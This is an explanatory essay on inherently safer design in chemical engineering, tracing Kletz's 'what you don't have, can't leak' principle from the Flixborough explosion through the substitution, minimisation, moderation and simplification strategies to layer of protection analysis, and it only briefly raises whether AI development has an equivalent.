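# Inherently safer design in chemical engineering, added protective systems, and whether AI has an equivalent

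## Flixborough and the idea of avoiding hazards

Inherently safer design, an approach from the chemical industry, means trying to remove or reduce a hazard before considering how to guard against it. A conventional plant may hold many tonnes of a flammable or toxic material and rely on alarms, automatic shutdowns, relief valves and trained operators to contain it. An inherently safer plant holds less of the material, uses a milder one, or runs at a lower temperature and pressure, so a failure can do less harm. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI (Imperial Chemical Industries), set out the approach in the late 1970s. Developers of AI models now face a similar choice. They can put safeguards around a model that can do something dangerous, or build a model that never learned to do it. It is an open question whether the chemical engineers' rule helps with that choice.

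Kletz's idea grew out of one accident in particular.

### The explosion at Flixborough

At about 4.53 p.m. on Saturday 1 June 1974, an explosion demolished Nypro's chemical works near the village of Flixborough in the east of England. It killed 28 people and injured 36 others on the site. Police recorded 53 casualties outside the site, hundreds more people had minor injuries, and a preliminary survey counted 1,821 damaged houses. These figures come from the Court of Inquiry's report, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975). The Court noted that many more people would have been in danger on an ordinary working day.

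The works made caprolactam, the raw material for one kind of nylon. When production started in 1967, the first step was to add hydrogen to phenol. Almost at once Nypro began designing a second plant, to raise capacity from 20,000 to 70,000 tons a year, and it finished the work in 1972. The new plant started instead from cyclohexane, a liquid that behaves much like petrol, and oxidised it with air. Six reactors stood in a row, each 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid ran from one to the next by gravity. The cyclohexane was at 155°C and at a pressure 8.8 kg/cm² (about 8.5 atmospheres) above that of the surrounding air. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, that temperature was 75°C above cyclohexane's normal boiling point, so only the pressure kept it liquid.

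About 94% of the liquid leaving the last reactor was still cyclohexane, which the plant separated by distillation and recycled. For every tonne that reacted, nearly 16 tonnes passed through unchanged. The low conversion was deliberate, because the reaction was slow and pushing it further produced unwanted by-products (Carver, Manton and colleagues, 2023, *Flixborough*). The plant therefore held a large inventory (the quantity of hazardous material present at one time) for a modest output. Other nylon manufacturers ran much the same process, and the industry regarded it as best current practice.

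On the evening of 27 March 1974 staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and by the next morning they had found a crack about six feet long in its outer shell. Managers decided to take the reactor out, join the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, and restart. The openings were 28 inches across, but the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Because the two openings were at different heights, the fitters welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg and bolted it between two flexible steel bellows. The post of works engineer was vacant, and Nypro had no mechanical engineer on site who was qualified to deal with a novel problem. Nobody worked out that the pressure would push the bellows sideways, a load they were not designed for. Nobody consulted the bellows maker's guide or the British Standard, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff tested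 the finished pipe for leaks at up to 9 kg/cm². A strength test to the British Standard would have gone above 11 kg/cm², and the Court thought it would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

The pipe held for two months. On 1 June the plant was starting up again after repairs to an unrelated leak, and the Court concluded that the pressure had probably risen slightly above normal, to around 9.2 kg/cm², still below the 11 kg/cm² at which the safety valves would open. No operator had been careless. The bellows at both ends of the pipe tore, leaving two 28-inch holes, and 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and vaporised at once. The cloud ignited about half a minute later. The Court estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 15 to 45 tons of TNT. Eighteen of the 28 dead were in the control room, where nobody survived. Nypro had built it close to the reactors,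 as was then accepted practice.

### Two lessons from one accident

The Court's main finding was that Nypro had destroyed the integrity of a sound plant by adding the pipe. It said that every modification should be designed, built and tested to the same standards as the original plant. The Court also found nothing to suggest that the plant as first designed had posed an unacceptable risk, and it blamed the disaster wholly on a coincidence of errors that it thought very unlikely to recur.

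A short incident summary from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists four lessons from Flixborough: reviewing every modification, thinking hard about the location and strength of occupied buildings, giving staff clear roles and training, and legislating. The list does not include keeping a smaller inventory of chemicals.

The other lesson concerns why so much hot cyclohexane was there to escape. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, accept that the poor engineering of the bypass was the principal cause. But they add, as others had before them, that the consequences would have been much less severe with a smaller inventory, cyclohexane kept below its atmospheric boiling point, or a control room further away. The Court came close to this lesson in places. It observed that nobody who designed or built the plant had envisaged a major disaster happening in an instant,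 and that such a disaster was possible wherever a plant held large amounts of potentially explosive material. It also suggested that money spent on making the original plant safer might often bring a better return than elaborate safety systems. It did not develop the idea further because its task was to find the causes quickly and identify immediate lessons, and the minister had already announced an expert committee on the hazards of large plants.

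Someone could accept every fact in the Court's account and draw either lesson, depending on how far they trust containment. Engineering bypasses properly is enough if good engineering can make a rupture of this size so rare that nobody need plan for one. The Court's own evidence gives some reason to doubt that it can. The fifth reactor's stainless steel lining had held the liquid in until the crack was at least six feet long, which the Court said alarmed it. When the plant restarted on 1 April, nobody knew whether the other five reactors had cracks too, and the Court wrote that such a crack could have led to a disastrous rupture. Tests a few days later supported the staff's belief that the fifth reactor was a special case, because they had sprayed it with cooling water and the nitrates in the water had attacked the steel. Even so, a fault unrelated to the bypass might have released the same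 sort of cloud, and no rule about temporary pipes would have prevented it.

The danger also depends on more than the quantity of material. Nypro stored 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane on the site, about 1,200 tonnes, or around a hundred times what escaped. The Court found that the stored liquids had no effect on the disaster, while Carver and colleagues think they probably fed the fires, which burned for ten days. On either view, the explosion came from the small share of cyclohexane that was hot and under pressure, and emptying the storage tanks would have done little to prevent it.

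### "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak"

Kletz trained as a chemist, joined ICI in 1944 and spent 16 years running plants. In 1968, after accidents killed five people in three years at one ICI works, the company made him a technical safety adviser, a new kind of job. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, he contributed to a government enquiry into the wider implications of Flixborough. He argued that the explosion was so devastating because the process was so inefficient, and that the best way to make such a plant safer was to convert more of the cyclohexane on each pass and so keep less of it in the plant.

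Kletz liked to point out that the danger and the waste had the same source. In his later conference paper *Inherently Safer Plants*, he described the recycled material as getting a series of "free rides". The owner of a low-conversion plant pays for large vessels, heating and pumping to move liquid that mostly comes out unchanged. A smaller inventory needs smaller equipment, so his case was easier to put to a company than most safety proposals, whose only return is avoiding an accident.

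In 1977 Kletz gave the Jubilee Lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry (SCI), titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", and the journal *Chemistry and Industry* printed it in May 1978. The chemical engineer Dennis Hendershot writes in an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) that Kletz asked whether process plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic materials, whether less hazardous materials would work, and whether the high temperatures and pressures were necessary. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) reports that in the 1970s ICI made inherently safer design a procedure for every project and allowed Kletz to publish on it.

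He first called such plants "intrinsically safer", but electrical engineers already used "intrinsically safe" for certain equipment they could install where the air might be flammable. The word became "inherently" to avoid confusion.

Few of the individual ideas were new. Kletz said that some chemical engineers had always been conscious of the need to avoid hazards, but that nobody had studied the subject systematically until Flixborough. He changed when designers asked whether a hazard could be avoided. Most had trusted themselves to control hazards, and they accepted whatever inventory the design called for without thinking about its size. According to Flavell-While, that confidence did not fully disappear until 1984, when a toxic gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands.

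The 1978 article was more modest than its title. Kletz wrote that he was not suggesting a ban on plants with large inventories, since alternative processes would take time to develop and might often prove impossible. Four years after Flixborough, he was still sure that good design and operation could keep a large inventory under control where one was essential. He asked only that the designers of new plants "make a low inventory one of our aims", and he expected that in many cases they would find that they could. Under his rule, designers would consider whether they could reduce the inventory before considering how to control it, and the answer could differ from case to case. Some hazards cannot be removed without giving up the product. Hendershot's example is gasoline, which is both useful and dangerous because it burns. A refinery can hold less of it at a time but cannot make it nonflammable.

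### Hazard, risk and four kinds of measure

Kletz's argument depends on the distinction between hazard and risk. A hazard is a property of a material, process condition or system that can cause harm. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, gives the example of a cylinder of air compressed to 500 pounds per square inch, where the hazard is the energy stored in the air. Putting a cage around the cylinder, fitting a relief valve or forbidding people to drop it lowers the risk, perhaps by a great deal, but leaves that energy unchanged. Reducing the hazard requires a lower pressure or a smaller cylinder. In Hendershot's terms, a hazard belongs to the material or its conditions of use, and it goes away only when one of those changes. The term "inherently safer" therefore always needs a named hazard, because a design can be inherently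 safer with respect to fire and worse with respect to poisoning.

Safety engineers sort their measures into four categories. Hendershot explains them using the example of a lawn mower, whose hazard is its sharp, fast-spinning blade.

An inherent measure removes the hazard or makes it much smaller. A string trimmer cuts grass with no blade at all. (Hendershot also offers sheep, while conceding that they bring safety problems of their own.)

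A passive measure leaves the hazard in place and controls it just by being there, without sensors or moving parts. For example, the metal deck over a mower's blade keeps hands and feet away while the blade spins.

Active measures detect something and respond. A "dead man" switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle.

Procedural measures work through people following rules, as when an operator has learned to wear steel-toed shoes and safety glasses.

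The last three together make up what Kletz called added-on protection. Hendershot says that the four usually, though not always, run in that order from most to least reliable. They differ in what has to go right for them to work. With the string trimmer, nothing has to go right to prevent a blade injury. The deck has to still be attached, the switch has to sense the released handle and act on it, and the operator has to remember the shoes every time. Kletz distinguished firmly between the first two. He wrote that fire insulation is passive but can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back, whereas a plant that uses a non-flammable material has no fire to insulate against. A real plant has many hazards and needs measures of all four kinds.

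The categories are harder to separate than the mower example suggests. Suppose a runaway reaction could produce a pressure of at most 120 pounds per square inch, and the designer puts it in a vessel built to withstand 200. The vessel would prevent damage without any sensor, valve or instruction to follow. In 2004 Hendershot classed this as passive, because the pressure can still arise and the vessel merely contains it. In his 2012 article he raised a similar case and said that people might disagree over whether to call it inherent or passive, but that this did not matter so long as the design was appropriate.

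For a designer that is probably right, but people do misapply the labels, usually by choosing the more flattering one. Murphy and Ackroyd describe a 2008 explosion at an insecticide plant in West Virginia, where a shield and water cannons protected a nearby tank of toxic methyl isocyanate, and they present this as a success for inherent safety. By Hendershot's definitions the shield is passive and the cannons are active, and the methyl isocyanate was there throughout. One way to test a doubtful case is to ask what happens as the equipment ages. A strong vessel can contain a runaway reaction only while it stays strong, and the fifth reactor at Flixborough was presumably strong enough when Nypro installed it. If the reaction cannot produce high pressure, safety from overpressure does not depend on the condition of the steel.

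Within the inherent category, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body within AIChE, distinguishes four strategies:

- Substitute: use a less hazardous material, chemistry or process.
- Minimise: have less of the hazardous material, and smaller equipment wherever conditions are hazardous.
- Moderate: use the material in a less hazardous form or under milder conditions.
- Simplify: leave out complexity that the process does not need.

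In his own list, Kletz called minimising "intensification" and moderating "attenuation". His fourth entry was limiting the effects of a failure through the design itself, without adding protective equipment.

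## Removing or shrinking the hazard

A designer can only remove a hazard that somebody has noticed. Chemical companies look for hazards with checklists and with formal exercises such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant's drawings and asks what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or a temperature rose too high. For each hazard they find, Hendershot wants the designer to ask whether a redesign could eliminate it or, if not, reduce the damage it might do. The four strategies are ways to look for such a redesign. Substitution is the natural one to try first, because if the plant stops using a hazardous material, there is no need to reduce the amount or dilute it.

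### Substitute

Manufacturers can sometimes remove a hazard by making the same product from different materials or through a different reaction. For many years, producers of acrylate esters, which are used in paints and adhesives, relied on the Reppe process, which combines acetylene, carbon monoxide and an alcohol using nickel carbonyl and hydrogen chloride. Acetylene is flammable and reactive, carbon monoxide is flammable and toxic, nickel carbonyl is toxic and a suspected carcinogen, and anhydrous hydrogen chloride is toxic and corrosive. Most producers now oxidise propylene to acrylic acid and react that with the alcohol. The new route removes all four hazardous materials and leaves mainly the danger of fire, since propylene burns. Hendershot calls it inherently safer than the Reppe process but not inherently safe.

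Makers of acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics, had a similar choice. *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* (Edwards, 2014) describes a more hazardous route that combines acetylene with hydrogen cyanide, and another that starts from propylene, ammonia and oxygen and has much smaller explosion and poisoning hazards. In both industries the safer chemistry needs different reactors and purification equipment, so a company adopts it by building a new plant.

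Some water utilities have replaced chlorine with a less hazardous disinfectant in plants that were already running. Many utilities store chlorine as a liquid under pressure, and if it escapes it turns into a toxic gas that can drift a long way. In January 2005 a train crash at Graniteville, South Carolina, released 11,500 gallons of chlorine, killing nine people and injuring at least 529. The usual replacement is a solution of sodium hypochlorite, a stronger version of household bleach. If it spills it stays liquid, and staff can contain and recover it.

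The Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, four miles from the Capitol, serves more than two million people. According to Hawkins, in *Preventing Chemical Terrorism*, his testimony to Congress as head of the utility, six 90-ton railcars of chlorine and sulphur dioxide were on the site on 11 September 2001. (In the Washington Post, Leonnig and Hsu (2001), in *Fearing Attack, Blue Plains Ceases Toxic Chemical Use*, counted ten cars.) The works used the sulphur dioxide to remove leftover chlorine from the water. Within 60 days the staff had a temporary bleach system running and the railcars were gone, and they finished the permanent system in October 2003. The change cost $16.4 million, and annual chemical costs rose from about $800,000 to more than $2 million. Hawkins said it removed the threat to 1.7 million people living nearby, which makes the capital cost about ten dollars a person.

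Most sewage works that give up chlorine gas switch to hypochlorite delivered by truck. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed managers at 23 large works that had given up the gas or planned to. GAO's *Securing Wastewater Facilities* (2007) reports that 17 chose delivered hypochlorite, mainly because it cost least to install. Two were going to make hypochlorite on site from salt and water, and four chose ultraviolet light. By 2010, more than 550 US utilities had switched to less dangerous methods, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *More than 550 utilities now using potentially safer chemicals*.

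Bleach solution is bulkier than the chlorine gas it replaces. Scientific American's *Debate Rises on Whether to Ban Chlorine* gives its strength as about 14% chlorine, so a plant needs roughly seven times the weight, and one 90-ton railcar of chlorine becomes some 640 tons of bleach. Sunlight and warmth also break bleach down, so a plant cannot reduce deliveries by storing a large supply. At Western Branch in Maryland, the managers planned to spend $4 million on ultraviolet light, partly to keep the extra trucks off local roads. A plant of similar size in Virginia had installed bleach for about $1.2 million. Ultraviolet light may not work in cloudy water, though.

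Hypochlorite has chemical hazards too. The Washington Aqueduct, which supplies the city's drinking water, planned to switch to it a few years after Blue Plains. Perey (2009), in *Decision Rationale for Approval of Washington Aqueduct Treatment Changes*, reviewed the plans for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and listed four contaminants that might be in the solution or form in it: chlorate, chlorite, perchlorate and bromate. To slow the hypochlorite's breakdown, the Aqueduct would keep only 17 to 23 days' supply, in climate-controlled rooms. The switch would also add a little sodium to the water and might make it slightly more alkaline, which weakens chlorine's effect on the parasite *Giardia*. At one of the two plants, the estimated kill in the worst month fell from 6.6 to 6.0, on a scale where each unit means ten times fewer survivors and the legal minimum is 3. The EPA approved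 the plan and called it a safety improvement.

That seems the right judgement, and it shows that substitution usually goes wrong when the designer compares the two materials only on the hazard that prompted the change. Hawkins told Congress that there was "no longer any risk to the public" at Blue Plains. The switch removed the risk of a chlorine cloud there, but the works still depends on regular truck deliveries and on a manufacturer who handles chlorine to make the bleach. A replacement may also do the job less well. Kletz described a purifier that passed helium over very cold carbon, which could soak up oxygen from contaminated gas and explode. Silica gel cannot burn, but it is a less efficient purifier.

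### Minimise

Kletz thought the best way to prevent a leak of hazardous material was to use so little that it would hardly matter if all of it escaped. If a plant must use the material, the designer can ask how much the process needs at any moment and why the plant holds more than that.

A factory at Monthey in Switzerland, which belonged to Ciba-Geigy and later to Novartis, kept up to 25,000 kg of liquid phosgene because its reactor could not vary its output to match demand. The factory uses phosgene to make crop-protection chemicals. Phosgene is a gas above 8°C, and it damages the lungs, sometimes hours after the victim has breathed it. Delseth (1998), in *Production industrielle avec le phosgène*, writes that deaths can begin at a dose equal to 30 parts per million for ten minutes. From 1969 the factory made its own phosgene by passing carbon monoxide and chlorine over activated carbon.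 The buildings that used it needed different amounts at different times, so the factory liquefied the gas, stored it, and evaporated it on request.

In the late 1970s a team under W. Regenass investigated whether a reactor could instead make phosgene only as its users needed it. They developed one, and the factory began producing phosgene this way in December 1984. The whole system, including the pipe to the users, then held 70 kg of gas.

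Seventy kilograms of phosgene is still dangerous. As pure gas it would fill about 17 cubic metres, enough to bring more than half a million cubic metres of air to 30 parts per million, assuming even mixing. So the factory kept its added protection. Every vessel and pipe that might contain phosgene has a second casing around it. Air flows continuously through the gap, past analysers that detect leaks, and on to two washing towers of caustic soda that keep working in a power failure. Delseth calls the installation intrinsically safe, but by Hendershot's definitions only the cut from 25,000 kg to 70 kg is inherent.

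Chemists are trying to shrink the quantity further. At Kobe University, Tsuda Akihiko's group has used ultraviolet light to make phosgene from relatively safe chemicals in the same vessel where it is consumed, so no pipe has to carry it.

Reactors offer more scope for shrinking than any other equipment, according to Kletz, because many reactions are slow and slow reactions need large vessels. Often the chemistry is fast enough and something else, such as poor mixing, slows the reaction. Hendershot describes a company that moved a batch chlorination from a stirred tank to a loop reactor, which mixes the contents intensively. The new reactor was one-third the size, finished a batch in a quarter of the time and halved chlorine use, to the theoretical minimum. If batch size shrank in proportion to the vessel, the smaller reactor could make a third more product per day.

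Hendershot analyzes a nitration in the same way. In the batch process, operators slowly fed nitric acid into a reactor of about 6,000 gallons. The acid is dissolved in water and the reaction takes place in an oily liquid that contains the raw material, so the acid has to cross from the water into the oil. The speed of the process depends on how well the reactor mixes in the acid, how much surface the two liquids share, and how fast the reactor can remove heat. Vigorous stirring breaks one liquid into finer droplets, which increases the shared surface, and a larger cooling area removes heat faster. A continuous reactor designed around these limits needed a volume of only about 100 gallons.

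#### What a smaller inventory buys in an explosion

Blast engineers use a rule known as Hopkinson–Cranz scaling to compare explosions of different sizes. An explosion releases energy *E*, and by the time the blast has travelled a distance *r* it has spread that energy through a volume proportional to *r*³. The overpressure, meaning the rise in air pressure above normal, depends on the energy per unit of volume, and so on *E*/*r*³. Two explosions therefore produce the same overpressure at distances in proportion to the cube roots of their energies. If every kilogram releases the same energy, mass can stand in for energy:

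*r*₂ / *r*₁ = (*m*₂ / *m*₁)^(1/3)

Cutting the exploding mass to a tenth reduces the damage distance to 0.1^(1/3), or about 46%, of its original value. Damage that reached 1,000 metres would reach 464 metres. The area within that distance is proportional to the square of the distance, so it falls to about 22%.

| Exploding mass, compared with before | Distance to the same overpressure | Area within that distance |
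|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 79% | 63% |
| 1/8 | 50% | 25% |
| 1/10 | 46% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 22% | 5% |

Halving the mass shortens the distance by only about a fifth, so small cuts help little. The rule treats the explosion as coming from a single point on open, flat ground with no buildings in the way. A vapour cloud is wide and burns unevenly, so the rule is poor close to the cloud and better further out. Using the area to estimate how many people would be harmed assumes that people are spread evenly around the plant, but at Flixborough most of the dead were in one room. The mass in the formula is the mass that explodes, which may be a small part of what the site holds.

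Splitting a hazardous inventory, unlike reducing it, can increase the expected damage. Suppose a company replaces one large unit with ten small ones, each holding a tenth of the material and as likely to explode as the large one was. Each explosion would damage 22% of the old area, but the expected area damaged over the years would roughly double (10 × 0.22 = 2.2). The worst accident would be smaller, as long as the units stand far enough apart that one explosion cannot set off another. Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on how much worse one large disaster is than several smaller ones. Regenass's team at Monthey did not face this trade-off because it had cut the total inventory.

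Toxic clouds do not follow the cube-root rule. How far they travel depends heavily on the weather and on how fast the material escapes.

#### What the stock was for

Minimising the stock of a hazardous material can create other hazards if the designer overlooks what the stock was for. A storage tank lets a plant keep running when a delivery is late. Without it, the plant may stop and start more often, and Hendershot lists more frequent shutdowns among the conflicting hazards to consider. He also warns that a one-inch pipe holds a quarter as much as a two-inch pipe but is mechanically weaker. A company that takes smaller deliveries more often may move some of the danger onto the road.

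The people who will run smaller equipment also have to accept it. Kletz followed the progress of Higee, a compact rotating machine that could replace tall distillation columns at half the cost. It worked, but few companies bought it. Operating managers did not trust rotating equipment, and project managers thought the saving did not justify the risk of a delay because distillation was a small share of their total budget. Kletz proposed that large companies buy one or two each and cover any losses centrally, but he noted that many had reorganised into separate businesses and no longer had a department that could pay for it.

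### Moderate

When a plant needs a large amount of a hazardous material, the designer may still be able to use it in a less dangerous form. Pure ammonia, for example, has a vapour pressure of 8.8 atmospheres at 21°C, so a plant must store it in a pressure vessel, and if the vessel fails the liquid boils at once into a toxic cloud. Edwards notes that the pressure of ammonia in a 19% solution in water is far below one atmosphere, so a spill forms a pool and gives off vapour slowly. Hendershot reports that one company switched from pure ammonia to a 28% solution for neutralising acid, which cut the distance a dangerous cloud could travel by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the leak.

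Refrigeration can also reduce the hazard. Monomethylamine, a toxic and flammable gas, boils at about −6°C, and plants usually keep it liquid under pressure. Hendershot gives the distance within which a leak could produce 500 parts per million, a level that emergency planners treat as life-threatening over an hour. The distance is 1.9 km with the storage tank at 10°C, 1.1 km at 3°C and 0.6 km at −6°C. Liquid cooled to its boiling point does not flash into vapour when it escapes, and it produces less of the fine spray that would otherwise blow downwind with the cloud.

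Solids also have milder forms. Fine plastic powder suspended in air can explode, and inside closed equipment the explosion can reach about 120 pounds per square inch. Hendershot describes precautions in each of the four categories. The inherent option is to handle the plastic as pellets, which are too coarse to form an explosive cloud. Otherwise, the designer could build the equipment to withstand more than 120 pounds per square inch (passive), fill it with an inert gas or fit explosion vents (active), or have the staff prevent sparks by earthing the equipment and keeping stray metal out of it (procedural). The pellets still burn, and they can shed some explosive dust if they grind against each other in a conveyor.

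Alfred Nobel's dynamite is an older case. In 1867 he soaked nitroglycerine, which explodes very easily, into an inert solid. Miners could carry the mixture more safely and still use it to blast rock.

The most common weakness of moderation is that somebody has to maintain the milder condition. A refrigerated tank stays cold only while the refrigeration works, and if that fails for long enough, the hazard rises back towards the 1.9 km figure. Dilution is about as permanent as substitution, because water stays mixed with ammonia without any help, but a plant that uses 28% ammonia must take in about 3.6 times the weight it would with pure ammonia and then deal with the water.

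### Simplify

Kletz wrote about eliminating "(hazardous)" equipment and operations. He put the word in brackets because he thought designers should eliminate all unnecessary equipment, hazardous or not. Every extra part can fail or corrode, and many accidents happen while people are building or maintaining equipment. So the designer asks what each item on the drawing is for and whether the process could do without it.

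The largest simplification that Hendershot describes is in the manufacture of methyl acetate, a solvent made from acetic acid and methanol. The reaction stops before using up its ingredients, leaving a mixture that the plant must separate. The original process needed a reactor, an extraction column and eight other columns. One company moved the reaction into a distillation column, where the product boils away as it forms, which keeps the reaction going. That column and two more replaced all ten pieces of equipment and eliminated most of the condensers, heaters, instruments, pipes and flanges.

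Some simplifications change only what people have to do. Hendershot gives estimates of how often operators read the wrong display on a control panel. When similar displays stand in rows and differ only in their labels, operators choose the wrong one about three times in a thousand. Lines on the panel that trace the process from one instrument to the next reduce this to about once in two thousand, and operators almost never choose the wrong display when it looks different from its neighbours. He does not think training can achieve the same reduction, since even astronauts and test pilots make such errors at significant rates.

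In another of Hendershot's examples, an operator could cause a runaway reaction by putting too much of one ingredient into a reactor. The designer adds a small tank that holds exactly the right amount and overflows back to storage if overfilled. A valve can connect the tank to the supply or to the reactor, but never to both at once, so an operator would have to fill and empty the tank many times to overcharge the reactor. The tank makes a runaway less likely but no less violent, so the hazard is unchanged. Hendershot counts this as inherently safer because the tank is part of the process rather than a device added to it, but he concedes that this reading is "more controversial". The design does not qualify under the narrower definition, which requires the hazard itself to shrink.

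Simplifying often goes wrong because people disagree on what to count. A single batch reactor that carries out every step of a process is simple if you count vessels, but it needs connections for steam, cooling water, refrigerated brine and every ingredient, and an operator could open any of them at the wrong moment. Hendershot's alternative is a series of vessels, each built for one step and connected only to what that step needs. This requires more vessels, and usually more transfers between them, but allows fewer mistakes at each. Methyl acetate producers instead merged several steps into one column. Both designs can be right because the batch reactor's danger comes from wrong combinations, which separate vessels rule out, while the methyl acetate plant's comes largely from the number of joints and vessels that could leak.

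### Why the choices narrow

Each decision in a project limits the ones after it. While chemists are still choosing a route, they can reject a hazardous material and do some more laboratory work to find another route. Once the company has settled on the route, the designers have to work with its materials. They can still choose the type of reactor, the temperature, the site, and whether to build one large production line or several small ones. By the time they plan the layout and the individual pieces of equipment, the remaining choices are how far apart to place the equipment and how much each piece holds.

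A plant's layout can determine whether fluid circulates without pumps. Kletz mentions a new plant that copied an older one exactly, except that its floors were 10 feet apart instead of 8. The older plant had relied on warm fluid rising and cool fluid sinking for circulation, and the extra two feet stopped the flow. He found a similar fault in the nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its core was only a little lower than the steam generators that cooled it, and loops in the pipes trapped steam, so water could not circulate without pumps. With better layouts, natural circulation can carry about 25% of full power, while a reactor that has shut down gives off only about 6%. Floor heights are easy to change during design, but hardly anyone would attempt it in a finished building.

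Redesigning a running plant adds the costs of lost production, scrapped equipment and retraining. Edwards concludes that inherent safety is easier to design in than to retrofit. Yet Monthey had been making phosgene for 15 years when it eliminated its stock of the chemical, and Blue Plains took only weeks to remove its railcars. The technical obstacles at Blue Plains cannot have been large. The Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Plants Fail to Cut Hazards as Concerns of Terrorism Grow* says a 1991 study had already recommended bleach there. Hawkins says the switch was in the utility's ten-year capital plan before the attacks, and that the attacks sped it up.

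Most late changes are smaller. In a survey of existing plants, the AIChE's magazine CEP (2023) describes one that found important relief valves fitted backwards after maintenance, because the two ends were identical. The plant changed the flanges so that the valves would fit only the right way round. Another idea is to put the heating and cooling of a process on the same electrical supply, so that a power cut that stops the cooling stops the heating too. A company can also heat a distillation column with something that never gets hot enough to burst it. (CEP files dikes and blast walls under moderation as well, though in Hendershot's scheme these are passive protection.)

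Accidents and near misses give engineers another chance to ask whether a hazard can be removed or reduced. In one case Hendershot describes, a pipe burst in an empty building at a plant that made methyl isothiocyanate. For more than 20 years, operators had left that pipe full of waste liquid after each transfer. Laboratory work showed that the liquid had decomposed, not simply expanded in a closed pipe as investigators first suspected. A faulty controller had let the steam heating run too hot, and water in the waste had promoted the reaction. The investigators then found several other places where the same thing could happen. The company kept water out of those vessels where it could, and it added temperature cut-outs and larger relief devices. It had to dispose of the streams that contained water instead of recycling them, but it judged this the smaller problem.

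### Gasoline, and hazards that are the point of the product

Some hazards, like the flammability of gasoline, remain at every stage because they are what the customer is paying for. In his AIChE article, Hendershot explains that a refinery has no inherently safer option for the process as a whole with respect to fire, but that designers can make parts of the plant inherently safer by keeping less stock between steps and choosing pumps, pipes and procedures that leave fewer ways for the gasoline to escape.

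The other materials in this section can also be sorted by whether the property that makes them useful is the one that makes them dangerous. Chlorine is useful at a water works because it kills microbes, and it endangered Washington because it is a gas that drifts. Bleach keeps most of chlorine's ability to kill microbes but does not drift as a gas. Ammonia neutralises acid just as well when it is dissolved in water. Phosgene is harder to make safer, because the reactivity that chemists want is also what destroys lungs. The engineers at Monthey could cut the quantity but could not make the material milder. Dynamite still has to explode, so Nobel could only make it harder to set off by accident.

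With gasoline, the overlap is almost complete. Removing the fire hazard would require drivers to switch to something else, which a refinery's designers cannot decide, so they still have to protect against fire.

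## Adding protective layers and calculating what they are worth

Engineers who design protective systems also rank them second to removing the hazard. The introduction to IEC 61511, the main standard for automatic protection in process plants, states that in most situations safety is "best achieved by an inherently safe process design", and that a company can add protective systems to deal with the remaining risk (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2017). According to *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a white paper from the process safety firm Primatech, the second edition added that such a design is sometimes impossible or impractical. Gasoline is one example. Another is a reaction that releases a lot of heat, when the company needs the product and has found no gentler way to make it.

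Suppose a reactor of that sort is cooled by water running through a jacket around it, and the designers have already made it as small as they can. If the water stops, the contents warm up, the reaction speeds up and releases heat even faster, and the pressure can rise until the vessel bursts. The designers now have to choose which protective layers to add and decide when they have added enough.

### The usual layers

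The control system measures the temperature and adjusts the water valve to hold it steady. Because this system is always running, accidents often start with its failure. If the temperature climbs too far, an alarm sounds and an operator shuts off the feed. If nobody responds, an automatic trip shuts off the feed at a somewhat higher temperature. The trip, which engineers call a safety instrumented system, consists of a sensor, a relay or small computer that triggers the shutoff, and a valve.

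A relief valve is simpler. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the vessel forces it open, letting the contents out to a safer place. If the vessel bursts anyway, a dike or wall can hold back the spilled liquid while emergency crews move people away and fight any fire.

A protection layer is a safeguard that could stop the accident by itself. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when needed. Most of the values below come from *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). The values for the control system and the alarm are the lowest that a company can normally claim under IEC 61511.

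| Layer | Type of measure | Usual PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Control system | Active | 0.1 |
| Alarm with operator response | Procedural | 0.1 |
| Automatic trip | Active | 0.1 to 0.001, depending on design |
| Relief valve | Active | 0.01, or 0.1 if someone could leave a closed valve in its path |
| Dike | Passive | 0.01 against a spreading pool |
| Emergency response | Procedural | Usually no credit |

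A dike does not contain vapour, so Bridges and colleagues give it no credit against fire when the escaping liquid is above its boiling point. By that rule, a dike around the hot cyclohexane at Flixborough would have received no credit against fire.

### Layer of protection analysis, step by step

In the mid-1990s, some draft standards would have required a trip of a fixed reliability wherever an accident could be severe enough, with little regard for the plant's other protection. Engineers at several companies wanted a way to give credit for all of a plant's protection, so they developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They presented it at a conference in 1997, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety published a textbook on it in 2001. William Bridges and Arthur Dowell, the textbook's principal authors, think engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses since.

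The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, usually a pair that a HAZOP team has already found. For the reactor, the cause is a loss of cooling and the consequence is a burst vessel that kills people nearby. The analyst then estimates how often the cause occurs, ignoring all protection. Plant records are the best evidence, though many analysts use published tables. In this example, the cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.

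The analyst then lists the safeguards and decides which count as protective layers. AIChE's *LOPA* gives three tests. A layer must be effective, meaning that it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. It must also be independent of the cause and of the other layers, and auditable, so that somebody can check that it still works.

Safeguards fail the first test more often than one might expect. After a fuel depot exploded at Buncefield in England in 2005, industry and regulators published guidance on LOPA in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Under that guidance, a layer needs a way to detect the danger, decide what to do, and do it in time. A high-temperature alarm only detects, so it becomes a layer only when combined with an operator who knows what the alarm means and a valve the operator can close before the reaction runs away. If the runaway takes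 five minutes and the operator needs ten, the alarm counts for nothing in the calculation.

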